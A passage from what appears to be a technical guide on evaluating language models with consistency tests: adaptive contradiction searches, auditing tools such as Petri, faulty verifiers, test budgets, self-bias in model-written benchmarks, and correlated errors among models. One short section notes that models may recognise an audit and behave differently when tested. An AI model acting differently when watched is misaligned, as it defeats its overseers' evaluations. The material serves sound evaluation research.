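A search can also start from one answer and look for a contradiction with it. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one model generated a claim and an examiner model wrote questions about it. After receiving the answers, the examiner could write follow-up questions for up to five turns before judging the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, the first model's claim was that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked it to name the Greek god of marriage, it answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner judged the claim incorrect.

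The examiners asked six or seven questions on average. When the verdict was decided by a majority of three examinations, they caught more than 70% of the false claims, and about four in five of the claims they rejected were false. Asking the model whether it was sure caught far fewer false claims.

Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with much of this success, but their results suggest that repetition matters more. They compare examinations without follow-ups to the majority version, whose three examinations vary because of their follow-up questions. Removing the follow-ups therefore also removes most of the benefit of voting. The next table includes the single examination and gives the average F1 score over four datasets. F1 combines the share of false claims caught with the share of rejections that were right.

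| Examiner and examined model | No follow-ups | One examination | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3 | 70 | 72 | 78 |
| ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B | 74 | 75 | 79 |

Follow-up questions by themselves add only about one point, and voting adds about five. These are old models, and a better examiner might make more use of the answers. Still, anyone who builds an adaptive search should compare it with trying more times.

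An examiner's verdict is also weaker evidence than a failed consistency check, because the examiner doesn't state a relation and may reject a claim based on its own knowledge rather than a contradiction. Between 9% and 15% of the examinations ended without a clear verdict, and Cohen and colleagues counted these as rejections. A builder can use this method to find candidates, then write the conflicting questions as a set with a stated relation and ask them again in fresh contexts.

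The examiner can't catch errors that are consistent with each other. In about 80% of the examinations where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examined model had given at least one other wrong answer. For instance, a model that had claimed an octahedron has eight vertices gave the same number when the examiner asked how many it has (the correct number is six).

*Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) reduces this problem by varying the questions. GPT-4o wrote several questions about each claim, including two yes/no questions with opposite correct answers. A model that is unsure and tends to say yes will contradict itself on these two questions, though it might make the same mistake on two paraphrases. Models contradicted themselves more on the skills where they were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.675.

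### Newer auditing tools

More recent tools automate more of the loop, but they mostly look for bad behaviour or broken rules instead of contradictions. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. An auditor model talks to the tested model, and a separate judge model scores the transcript. *Petri* (2025) reports results for 14 models, using 111 written starting instructions. Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has more than 170 starting instructions.

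A builder could instruct the auditor to look for contradictions. Petri can roll a conversation back to an earlier point, so the auditor could ask a question, go back, and ask its negation without the first answer in the tested model's context. It would still be worth scoring the answers with a formula where possible, to avoid possible mistakes by a judge model.

During a long audit, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make its scenarios more realistic for this reason. In a consistency search, many closely related questions in one conversation are easy to recognise as a test, which is another reason to ask each question in a separate conversation.

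*SpecEval* (2025) tests whether a model follows its developer's published rules, which is a different kind of consistency. A test-writing model proposes scenarios for each rule and scores its own test cases from 1 to 5 on how well they test the rule. The search rewards test quality rather than failures, which removes the incentive to write misleading tests. Reviewers also check a small subset by hand. A consistency search could likewise reward question sets that are both clearly valid and difficult, but it would probably find fewer failures for the same budget.

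*PROBE* (2026) goes further and trains a small model as the auditor. It looks for policy violations by *agents*, which are language models that can use tools such as search. The failures it finds can become *regression tests*, which developers rerun on each new version to check whether old faults have returned. *LLMORPH* is closer to the subject of contradictions, but it automates a test suite by applying fixed relations to existing inputs and does not search for questions that a model fails.

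Some of these tools still involve people. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) extends Ribeiro and Lundberg's tool so that users can describe in ordinary language the kind of test they want. This makes it easier to investigate a suspected failure that the generator would not have tested for.

### When the search rewards faulty questions

A search rewards question sets that appear to reveal a violation. When the tested model is fairly consistent, most of these apparent violations can come from invalid question sets, even if only a small share of the sets are invalid. False violations also distort the results of a fixed suite, but a search gives them to the generator as examples, so in the next round it will mostly imitate faulty questions.

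If a careful forecaster gave 0.99 and 0.01 to the reversed Starship and Mars questions described earlier, the arbitrage metric would score the set at 3.2, more than 300 times the threshold for a violation. A search for the highest score would therefore rank this set above almost any real contradiction.

A faulty scorer has the same effect. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) lists examples of replies that its classifier rated as toxic. One generated question was how to find out whether a cat is a good friend, and the classifier gave the tested model's polite reply, that cats can't be friends with humans, a 0.99 probability of being toxic. The paper also reports that no human participant drew out a reply rated above 0.5, and presents this as evidence of how effective automatic search is. But if replies like the one about cats are common among the high scores, part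 of automatic search's advantage comes from finding the classifier's mistakes.

The search selects sets that the first verifier has accepted, so it tends to collect that verifier's mistakes. The main remedy is a second verifier outside the loop, which should be a different model or a person. Its verdicts should never go back to the generator, because the search would then start to select for its mistakes too.

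An outside verifier made of models will also miss some faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had five models look for known faults in 50 tasks from a biology benchmark, and together they found 83.3%. Suppose a search reports 19 real violations and 30 false alarms. If an outside verifier caught the same share of the false alarms and rejected no real violations, 5 of the remaining 24 failures would be false alarms. The faults in the biology tasks were of a different kind from these false alarms, so a verifier could catch a larger or smaller share. People should therefore read at least a sample of the failures a search reports.

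People who write or review the questions also need to know the subject. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked progressive and conservative users to write inoffensive political statements that a program would wrongly rate as toxic. Other people accepted the statements twice as often when the users wrote about their own side's views. A reviewer who does not know about meningococcal disease may likewise miss a faulty threshold in a question about it.

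Capping the reward so that every violation above the threshold gets the same amount also helps, because an invalid set with a huge score then gets no more than a real contradiction. Replacing a judge model with a fixed rule removes some false alarms too. *PROBE* did this for four of its verifiers, but warns that the rules may miss violations that depend on meaning.

### When the search repeats one trick

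A search tends to make a generator repeat whatever has already worked. After Perez and colleagues trained their generator to draw offensive replies more than 40% of the time, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" A search for contradictions could similarly get stuck on one phrase, such as "by no means", and produce thousands of failures with the same cause.

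Perez and colleagues limited this with a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the generator's word choices move away from the original model's. A weak penalty gave the figures above. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as a set written by paid human testers. The report has to include the penalty because it changes both the number and the variety of failures.

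They measured variety with *Self-BLEU*, which compares the wording of each question with that of the others. A high value means that many questions share phrases. They compared each question with 1,000 others. Any such comparison should use a fixed number, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a close match. Self-BLEU measures only wording, so a search could find twenty different ways to make an unclear outcome count as no, and the questions would score as varied although the model fails all of them for the same reason.

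Grouping the failures and counting the groups is therefore better. Perez and colleagues sorted the questions that the model failed into 100 groups with similar wording. In a consistency search, a person can read a few question sets from each group and name the cause of the failures. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed near-duplicates and invalid tests before counting failures, and experts still found about five times as many failures per minute with the search tool as with the older method.

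The builder can also increase variety by limiting how many examples in a prompt come from one base question, or by restarting from new questions, as Fluri and colleagues did with new positions. Neither method guarantees different failures, because one weakness may be much easier to find than the rest.

Both problems leave traces in the logs if the program saves every candidate, including the ones it rejects.

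| What to log in each round | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates that the first verifier rejects | It rises from round to round | The generator is imitating faulty sets |
| Share of failures that the outside verifier rejects | It rises along with the violation rate | The search is finding the first verifier's mistakes |
| Answers of other models to the failed sets | Several models give the same "inconsistent" answers | The questions are faulty, or the models share an error |
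| Most common phrase in the failed sets | Its share keeps growing | The search is repeating one trick |
| Number of groups among the failures | It stays flat while failures increase | The search is repeating one trick |

### Fixing and reporting the budget

Almost any model will fail if the search is long enough. If 1 in 1,000 candidate question sets produces a contradiction, the chance of finding at least one is 10% after 100 candidates, 63% after 1,000 and over 99% after 5,000. A contradiction found by search therefore means little without the number of candidates tried.

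A success rate can also hide the number of attempts. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains models to draw out a described behaviour and gives its success rate for 25 samples per description. A figure "at 25 samples" could be the share of samples that succeed or the share of descriptions with at least one success. If each sample independently has a 5% chance of success, the first figure is 5% and the second is about 72%, so a report should specify which one it uses.

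The builder should fix the budget before the search starts and give each tested model the same amount. Otherwise, the builder may be tempted to stop soon after a success with one model and keep going with another. The budget should count the questions put to the tested model, since these are usually the largest cost, and the builder should report separately how much training the generator received. Time works as a budget when people take part, but then the order in which they use the tools matters. In Ribeiro and Lundberg's study of non-experts, users found about ten times as many failures per minute with the search tool as with the other tool. They always used the search tool second, after five minutes of practice on the same topic with the other tool, so some of that gain may come from experience. The study of experts randomized the order of the tools.

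Researchers should report how many question sets remain after each stage of the loop. For example, the generator might write 20,000 candidates, of which 14,000 pass the first verifier. The model might fail 600 of those, and 350 of the 600 might be confirmed as failures because the model fails them again and they pass the outside verifier. The 350 might fall into 12 groups. Researchers should also report the same figures for a generator with the same budget but no feedback. If that generator finds 300 confirmed failures in 40 groups, the search has added very little.

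## When the generator and the tested model share blind spots

A suite can reveal only the contradictions that its generator writes questions about and its verifier lets through. If the tested model has an error or omission in common with either of them, called a *shared blind spot*, the suite may never reveal the resulting contradictions. The risk is greatest when one model fills all three roles.

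Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the generator and as a tested model. Three of the other seven models they tested (GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview) came from the same developer. They don't discuss this overlap in the main text. Nobody seems to have measured how much such an overlap changes scores on a consistency suite, so the evidence has to come from studies of ordinary benchmarks and of language models used as judges.

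### Four ways a blind spot changes the score

In the table, a model's violation rate is "too low" or "too high" relative to the rate it would have on a fair sample of valid sets.

| Blind spot | Violation rate of a model that shares it | Violation rate of a model that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The generator never asks about a topic | Too low | Little affected |
| The generator's wording is familiar | Too low | Little affected |
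| The generator and the verifier accept a false relation | Too low, because real contradictions can pass | Too high, because correct answers can count as violations |
| The verifier rejects a valid set | Too low | Little affected |

A generator that is weak in a subject will probably write fewer questions about it. It may also report more often that it can't find a consequence, in which case the pipeline drops that set of questions. The test then omits the questions on which a similar model would most often contradict itself.

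A model may also misread a long paragraph of resolution criteria less often if the paragraph is phrased as the model itself would phrase it. Its low violation rate would then be weak evidence of how it handles questions that people write.

False relations do the most harm to comparisons between models. In the reversed set described earlier, the generator labels "a crewed Mars mission or a new Starship launch" as implying "a crewed Mars mission". A model that gives the first event 0.2 and the second 0.3 is inconsistent, because the second event can't be likelier than the first, yet it passes because its answers satisfy the generator's relation. A model that answers 0.99 and 0.01 is consistent but fails the test.

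Verifiers can also hide a contradiction by rejecting a good set. A valid negation of the question about Russia's Moon mission has to resolve to yes if the facts are unclear. If the verifier wrongly believes it should resolve to no, it will reject the set. A tested model with the same belief might give 0.01 to the mission and 0.94 to the negation, instead of 0.99. The suite would miss this misunderstanding because the verifier removed the set that would have exposed it.

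A verifier that shares a blind spot with the tested model can make the measured violation rate much too low, even when every set it keeps is valid. Suppose a suite has 1,000 valid sets, and 100 of them involve the model's blind spot. The model fails 50 of those and 45 of the other 900, so its violation rate is 9.5%. A verifier with the same blind spot rejects 80 of the 100, including 40 that the model would have failed. The model now fails 55 of the remaining 920 sets, or 6%. People who check a sample of those 920 sets will find nothing wrong, so they also need to check a sample of the rejected sets.

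### The advantage of answering one's own questions

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models gain on benchmarks they wrote themselves. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote questions and answers in mathematics and language understanding. All seven then took every test, along with human-written benchmarks on the same subjects.

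Some of the tests were harder than others, so the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. A model's *self-bias* is this relative score on its own benchmark minus its relative score on the human-written one:

$$B(M)=\frac{\text{accuracy of } M \text{ on its own benchmark}}{\text{average accuracy on that benchmark}}-\frac{\text{accuracy of } M \text{ on the human benchmark}}{\text{average accuracy on that benchmark}}$$

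If a model scores 60% on a human benchmark and 66% on its own, and the average score on both is 60%, its self-bias is 0.1. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

They then estimated separately how much wording, topics and wrong labels contributed. For wording, each model rephrased the human questions while the human answers stayed the same. For topics, OpenAI's o3-mini rephrased and answered the questions each model had written. For wrong labels, each model supplied the answer key for the human questions.

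| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Total self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Wrong labels | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Topics | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Wording | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The percentages are shares of the three causes added together, not of the total. The causes add up to a third more than the total in mathematics and about a fifth more in language understanding, so they overlap and the shares are approximate. But wrong labels are clearly the largest cause. A model that makes a mistake in the answer key tends to repeat it when it takes the test, and the mistake then counts as correct.

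The topic estimate is weaker than the other two because it used o3-mini in place of human annotators. If o3-mini makes the same mistakes as a tested model, its answer key also marks them as correct. The wrong-label estimate doesn't have this problem, because it compares each model's answer key with the human one. But memorisation is a problem for all the figures. A statistical test found signs that two of the seven models had seen the mathematics benchmark in training and that four had seen the language benchmark. That would raise their scores on the human benchmarks and make their self-bias look smaller than it is.

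Yuan and colleagues also prove that models, on average, agree with their own labels at least as often as with labels from a randomly chosen member of the group. If there are $T$ models and $p_i(y)$ is the probability that model $i$ answers $y$, the difference between the two agreement rates is

$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{y}\bigl(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\bigr)^2\;\ge\;0$$

Suppose one model answers yes to a question 90% of the time and another 30% of the time. Whatever the right answer is, they match their own labels 70% of the time on average, and labels from a random member of the pair 52% of the time. Models match their own labels more often on average, but an individual model may not. For example, a model that says yes 60% of the time matches 52% of its own labels but 60% of the labels from a model that always says yes.

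### Three models that each came first on their own test

Self-bias can change which model ranks first. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written each text scored its translations. The table shows average ranks, where 1 is best.

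| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

To separate the effect of writing the texts from the effect of judging the translations, they also scored the translations with an independent metric. Each model still did better on its own texts than on those of the other two, by 0.12 places for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT and 0.09 for Claude. When the models also judged the translations, these advantages grew to 0.26, 0.29 and 0.55.

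When the models had to supply a translation with each text, they wrote texts that they could translate better, which supports the idea that generators avoid what they can't do. On Bemba, Gemini's error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. A generator of consistency tests has to supply a relation with each set, so it may likewise favour subjects for which it can easily write relations.

Xu and colleagues conclude that self-bias is close to zero in languages the models know well, but on open-ended chat questions in English and Korean, this held only for Gemini and Claude. GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.2 places too high in English, Korean and Bemba, so writing a suite in English doesn't rule out self-bias. The study also used only three models, so each one's "true" rank depends on how just two others ranked it.

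They also found that self-bias matters less when strong models test weaker ones. Three weaker open-weight models were ranked nearly the same whichever of the three stronger models ran the test, except that GPT-4.1 ranked Qwen3-32B somewhat lower than the other two testers did. A strong generator is thus a safer choice for testing much weaker models than for testing its close rivals.

Newer work shows that models don't always favour their own answers when they judge. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that 8 of 20 models preferred their own, 9 preferred other models' answers, and 3 showed no clear preference. Because the bias varies between models, a builder can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

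Familiar wording explains only part of the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only texts that the judges found about equally predictable. In the most predictable quarter of texts, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and only 1.03 on a health benchmark, where 1 means no preference. Familiar wording therefore leaves much of the preference on the coding benchmark unexplained.

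### Different models make the same mistakes

Using a different model to generate the tests helps only to the extent that it and the tested model make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Data | Models | Items | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
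| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same architecture or a similar size. Accurate models also tended to share errors with each other, even if they came from different developers and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues found correlated errors in a third experiment too, where 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

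Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of this pattern. If a key is wrong, accurate models will all give the right answer, and the study will count it as a shared error. Such questions make up a larger share of the "errors" when the models are more accurate. Wrong keys are unlikely to explain agreement among weak models, which also miss many questions whose keys are correct.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they couldn't get credit for questions the grader had got wrong. A false relation in a consistency suite should have the same effect, which would make it especially hard for a model to show that it is better than the generator.

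Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-choice questions right. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, $\kappa$ is 0.28. The published measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each choice.

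Nine judge models marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because better models were also more similar to the judges, but after controlling for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51% on multiple-choice versions with known answers.

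In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They don't claim that similarity causes the judges' favouritism. Testing this would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

The closest evidence about logical relations comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine models assigned labels such as "contradiction" to about 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only

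$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=2.18$$

independent ones. When all nine were wrong, about half of their mistakes came from seeing a contradiction that wasn't there. A verifier with this habit could accept a false negation, such as the question about Russia cancelling its Moon programme, and reject a valid consequence.

### Models that check items they wrote

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) comes closest to a consistency test in which the generator is also the tested model. Each of ten models wrote an item that was supposed to have some property, then judged or answered the same item in a second call. For instance, a model had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then solve the new question. The study covers 3,951 such tests on 491 concepts from medicine, finance and other fields.

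Models sometimes disagreed with items they had written themselves. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example and listed its attributes, then denied that the line had all of them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-4o agreed with themselves almost perfectly on several tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on closely related ones.

The researchers then compared these results with a set of medical mistakes confirmed by clinicians. More self-consistent models also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on a medical exam. An increase of 0.1 in self-consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. This fits the idea that a model can agree with itself because it makes the same error twice.

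The evidence for this pattern is limited. It held across models, but within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about that concept. The study compared only ten models, and the association weakened considerably when one of the twelve tests was left out. In that test, a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then assesses it. Mancoridis and Hitzig also say that more work is needed to separate self-consistency from a habit of saying yes. Most importantly for test builders, no model judged items that another model had written, so the study can't show how much of the agreement came from the models having written the items themselves.

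### What carries over to a consistency suite

Most of these studies measure accuracy or answer quality. A consistency suite has no answer key, but the claimed relation serves as a label does, because it determines which answers count as errors. A false relation is like a wrong label, and either one raises the score of a model that repeats the generator's mistake.

Two models may fail invalid sets at different rates, for example because one of them wrote the suite, and this distorts a comparison between them. Suppose that 5% of the sets are invalid and that both models violate 5% of the valid ones. If the model that wrote the suite fails only 20% of the invalid sets and the other model fails 60%, their observed violation rates are 5.75% and 7.75%, so the other model looks about a third more inconsistent.

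The figures of 67% and 80% for wrong labels shouldn't be applied to consistency suites. About 12% of the labels in the study by Yuan and colleagues were wrong, by o3-mini's judgement, and a well-checked consistency suite might have far fewer false relations. Topics and wording would then account for a larger share of the self-bias. The study's proof doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the label and the answer are the same kind of output, whereas a consistency suite compares a relation with a set of probabilities.

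When answers are probabilities, a formula scores them, which mostly removes the bias of a model judge preferring its own style. The verifier still judges the question sets and may be more lenient with sets it wrote. When answers are free text and a model compares them, both the verification and the comparison can introduce bias.

### A crossed test

A builder can measure self-bias by having several models write test suites and running every suite on every model. The following violation rates are invented. Each number in brackets is the difference, in percentage points, from the rate that the row and column averages predict.

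| Tested model | Suite by A | Suite by B | Suite by C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **6% (−3.0)** | 11% (+1.0) | 13% (+2.0) | 10.0% |
| B | 10% (+1.3) | **7% (−2.7)** | 12% (+1.3) | 9.7% |
| C | 12% (+1.7) | 13% (+1.7) | **9% (−3.3)** | 11.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.3% | 11.3% | 10.3% |

Every model comes first on its own suite, but that alone doesn't prove self-bias. Model A might simply be consistent, or its suite might be easy. The averages allow for both:

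$$\text{predicted rate}=\text{row average}+\text{column average}-\text{overall average}$$

For model A on its own suite, this gives a predicted rate of 10.0 + 9.3 − 10.3 = 9.0%. The actual rate is 6%, 3 points lower. On average, the three own-suite rates are 3 points lower than predicted.

The full advantage is larger than 3 points because each own-suite result also lowers the averages used for the prediction. Own-suite rates average 7.3% and the others 11.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. With $n$ models and $n$ suites, dividing the average difference from the prediction by $1-1/n$ gives the same gap, here 3 ÷ ⅔ = 4.5.

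*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies the same logic to medical answers. It compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks other models give that answer, so a model can't appear biased just because it writes good answers.

The test needs enough sets to rule out chance. With 500 sets in each suite and violation rates near 10%, a gap of 4.5 points has a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 points either way, if the results are independent. With 100 sets, the interval is about 4.2 points either way, so it would barely exclude zero. Sets that share a base question widen the interval further, which the cluster bootstrap described earlier can account for.

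Changing one part of the procedure at a time helps to find the cause of a gap:

- All the generators write from the same base questions, and then each writes its own base questions too. If the gap grows, choice of topic is part of the cause.
- A model that isn't being tested rewords the questions. If the gap shrinks, familiar wording is part of it, provided that the relations still hold.
- People remove the invalid sets from a sample of each suite. If the gap shrinks, false relations are part of it.
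- The generators first share one outside verifier, and then each verifies its own suite. If the gap grows, the verifiers' judgements are part of it.

The three generators should come from different developers. If A and B share a developer, each may also have an advantage on the other's test suite, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

A crossed test can't find a blind spot that all the models share, because the blind spot affects every result in the table. The work on correlated errors suggests that such blind spots are common. The best available check is to add a suite written by people, or one in which ordinary code supplies the relations. If all the models do much worse on that suite, someone should read the violations to see whether the questions are faulty or cover something the generators missed.

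### Comparing the remedies

Yuan and colleagues tested several remedies for self-bias. They first had the generators pool their topics, reword each other's questions and reconsider their answers after seeing the other models' answers. They then combined the benchmarks from different generators into one of the same size. The table shows how much self-bias remained.

| Remedy | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
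|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Pooled topics, rewording and checked answers | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| The same, with all generators mixed equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| The same, with a weighted mix | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The complete method also raised the average correlation between models' scores on generated and human-written benchmarks, from 0.655 to 0.833.

Mixing generators accounts for most of the reduction in self-bias, largely by diluting it. The models still do better on their own questions, but those questions are a small part of the mixed test. The mixes contained three to seven generators. If each mix size was equally common, a model wrote, on average, about 22% of the questions it answered. Taking 22% of the self-bias in the second row gives 0.022, 0.011 and 0.020, close to the figures in the third.

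Self-bias matters in a mixed suite when only some of the models being compared wrote questions for it. In the invented example, a model has a 4.5-point advantage on its own suite, so it gains 1.5 points on an equal mix of three suites, while a fourth model that wrote no questions gains nothing. A fair mix should therefore include questions from all the models being compared, or from none of them. Even then, the comparison is fair only if the models have similar self-bias.

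Adding more questions doesn't reduce self-bias. When Yuan and colleagues quadrupled the benchmark, the self-bias of an equal mix of generators stayed at 0.021. Their weighted mix gives more weight to generators whose tests rank models the way the whole mix does. With three generators, this reduced self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030, so a small suite might as well use equal weights. The weighting could also do harm by penalising a generator that avoids a mistake the others share.

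Another option is to leave each model's own sets out of its score. In *League of LLMs* (2025), models take turns writing mathematics questions for one another. Eight models compete, but only seven are ranked on each question, presumably because the model that wrote it is excluded. The drawback is that the models are then scored on different questions. In the invented example, A would average 12% and B 11%, but A's average would exclude the easiest suite. The fairer row averages differ by only a third of a percentage point.

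Choosing more varied questions targets topics and wording. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most repetitive texts from each generator with the 50 least repetitive. GPT-4.1's advantage fell from 0.30 places on the most repetitive texts to 0.20 on the least repetitive, and Gemini's fell from 0.24 to 0.17. Claude's fell from 0.21 to zero, although the paper describes its improvement as the most modest. Varied questions can still contain false relations, so choosing them can only supplement other remedies.

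A verifier from another developer is meant to catch false relations and wrongly rejected sets, but it still shares some errors with the generator. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in the random seed used for training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Using a different model therefore helps, as does adding a second or third judge, but unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

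| Remedy | Blind spots it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mix several generators | Any that the generators don't share | Favours models that contributed over those that didn't |
| Leave out a model's own sets | Any specific to that model | Models answer different sets |
| Have another model reword the questions | Familiar wording | Rewording can break the relation |
| Take topics from people or several models | Missing topics | Doesn't affect false relations |
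| Use a verifier from another developer | False relations and wrongly rejected sets | Models share many errors |
| Let code write the relation | False relations and wrongly rejected sets | Works for few kinds of question |
| Have people check accepted and rejected sets | False relations and wrongly rejected sets | Slow, and people miss faults too |

The builder of a new suite can reasonably start with an equal mix of generators from different developers, use code to write the relations wherever possible, and reserve the slowest checks for the sets most likely to hide a shared error. *JuryProbe* (2026) does something similar with factual claims. Because a panel of judges can all miss the same false claim, it also checks the riskiest acceptances against source documents. In a consistency suite, the riskiest sets would be those whose relation depends on an outside fact, such as the size of the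 world's population, or on a rule for unclear cases. A person can look up the fact or work through the rule without relying on the models.

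## What a consistency score says about correctness

A forecaster working from the false premise that a leading candidate has dropped out of an election might give her a 0.01 chance of winning, a 0.99 chance of not winning, and again a 0.01 chance of winning when the question is reworded. These answers pass the negation and paraphrase checks, but all three are badly wrong because they depend on that premise.

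For negation, a little algebra shows how much of the error a check can detect. The answers $f(P)$ and $1-f(\lnot P)$ are two probabilities for the same event. Let $m$ be the midpoint between them, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average Brier score of the two answers is

$$\frac{(f(P)-y)^2+(1-f(\lnot P)-y)^2}{2}=(m-y)^2+\frac{(f(P)+f(\lnot P)-1)^2}{4}$$

The last term is the part due to inconsistency. The other term is the error that would remain if the model gave the midpoint both times. With answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the average score is 0.305 if the event happens, and only 0.0025 of that comes from the inconsistency.

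Inconsistency also accounts for a small share of a recent system's error. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, GPT-5.1 with web search had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations, an average of 0.164. The average squared gap between the sum of its two answers and 1 was 0.047. A quarter of that, 0.012, is the part of the average score due to inconsistency, or about 7%.

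### Finding the wrong answer

A violation shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. In an example from the same paper, a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent answers are 0.45 and 0.45. If the right probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, switching to the consistent answers improves both forecasts. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first answer was right and the switch makes it wrong.

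Even then, the total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025. Moving to the nearest consistent answers never increases the total if the relation holds. But someone who cares only about the first question is worse off.

Even without an answer key, a consistency check can sometimes show which type of question has errors on average. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. If a model's answers are consistent, its probabilities for the three labels must average 1/3, whichever label is right. Jev's averaged 0.380, which is 0.047 too high. Its probabilities for questions of the form "Is it true that the label is not X?" averaged only 0.007 above the required 2/3. A label's probability and its negation's should sum to 1, and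 most of Jev's excess over 1 therefore came from the questions without "not". This doesn't show which individual answers were wrong.

### Correlation with accuracy

The main evidence that consistency correlates with accuracy comes from Paleka and colleagues. They tested eight models from 2024, most of them both with and without written reasoning, for 15 forecasters in all. Most forecasters answered 500 question sets per check, 200 built from forecasting sites and 300 from news, for a total of 5,000 across all checks. The expensive o1-preview answered only 50 per check. The researchers compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score on base questions with known outcomes.

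In the table below, a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Sites, arbitrage | News, arbitrage | Sites, frequentist | News, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Condcond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
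| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

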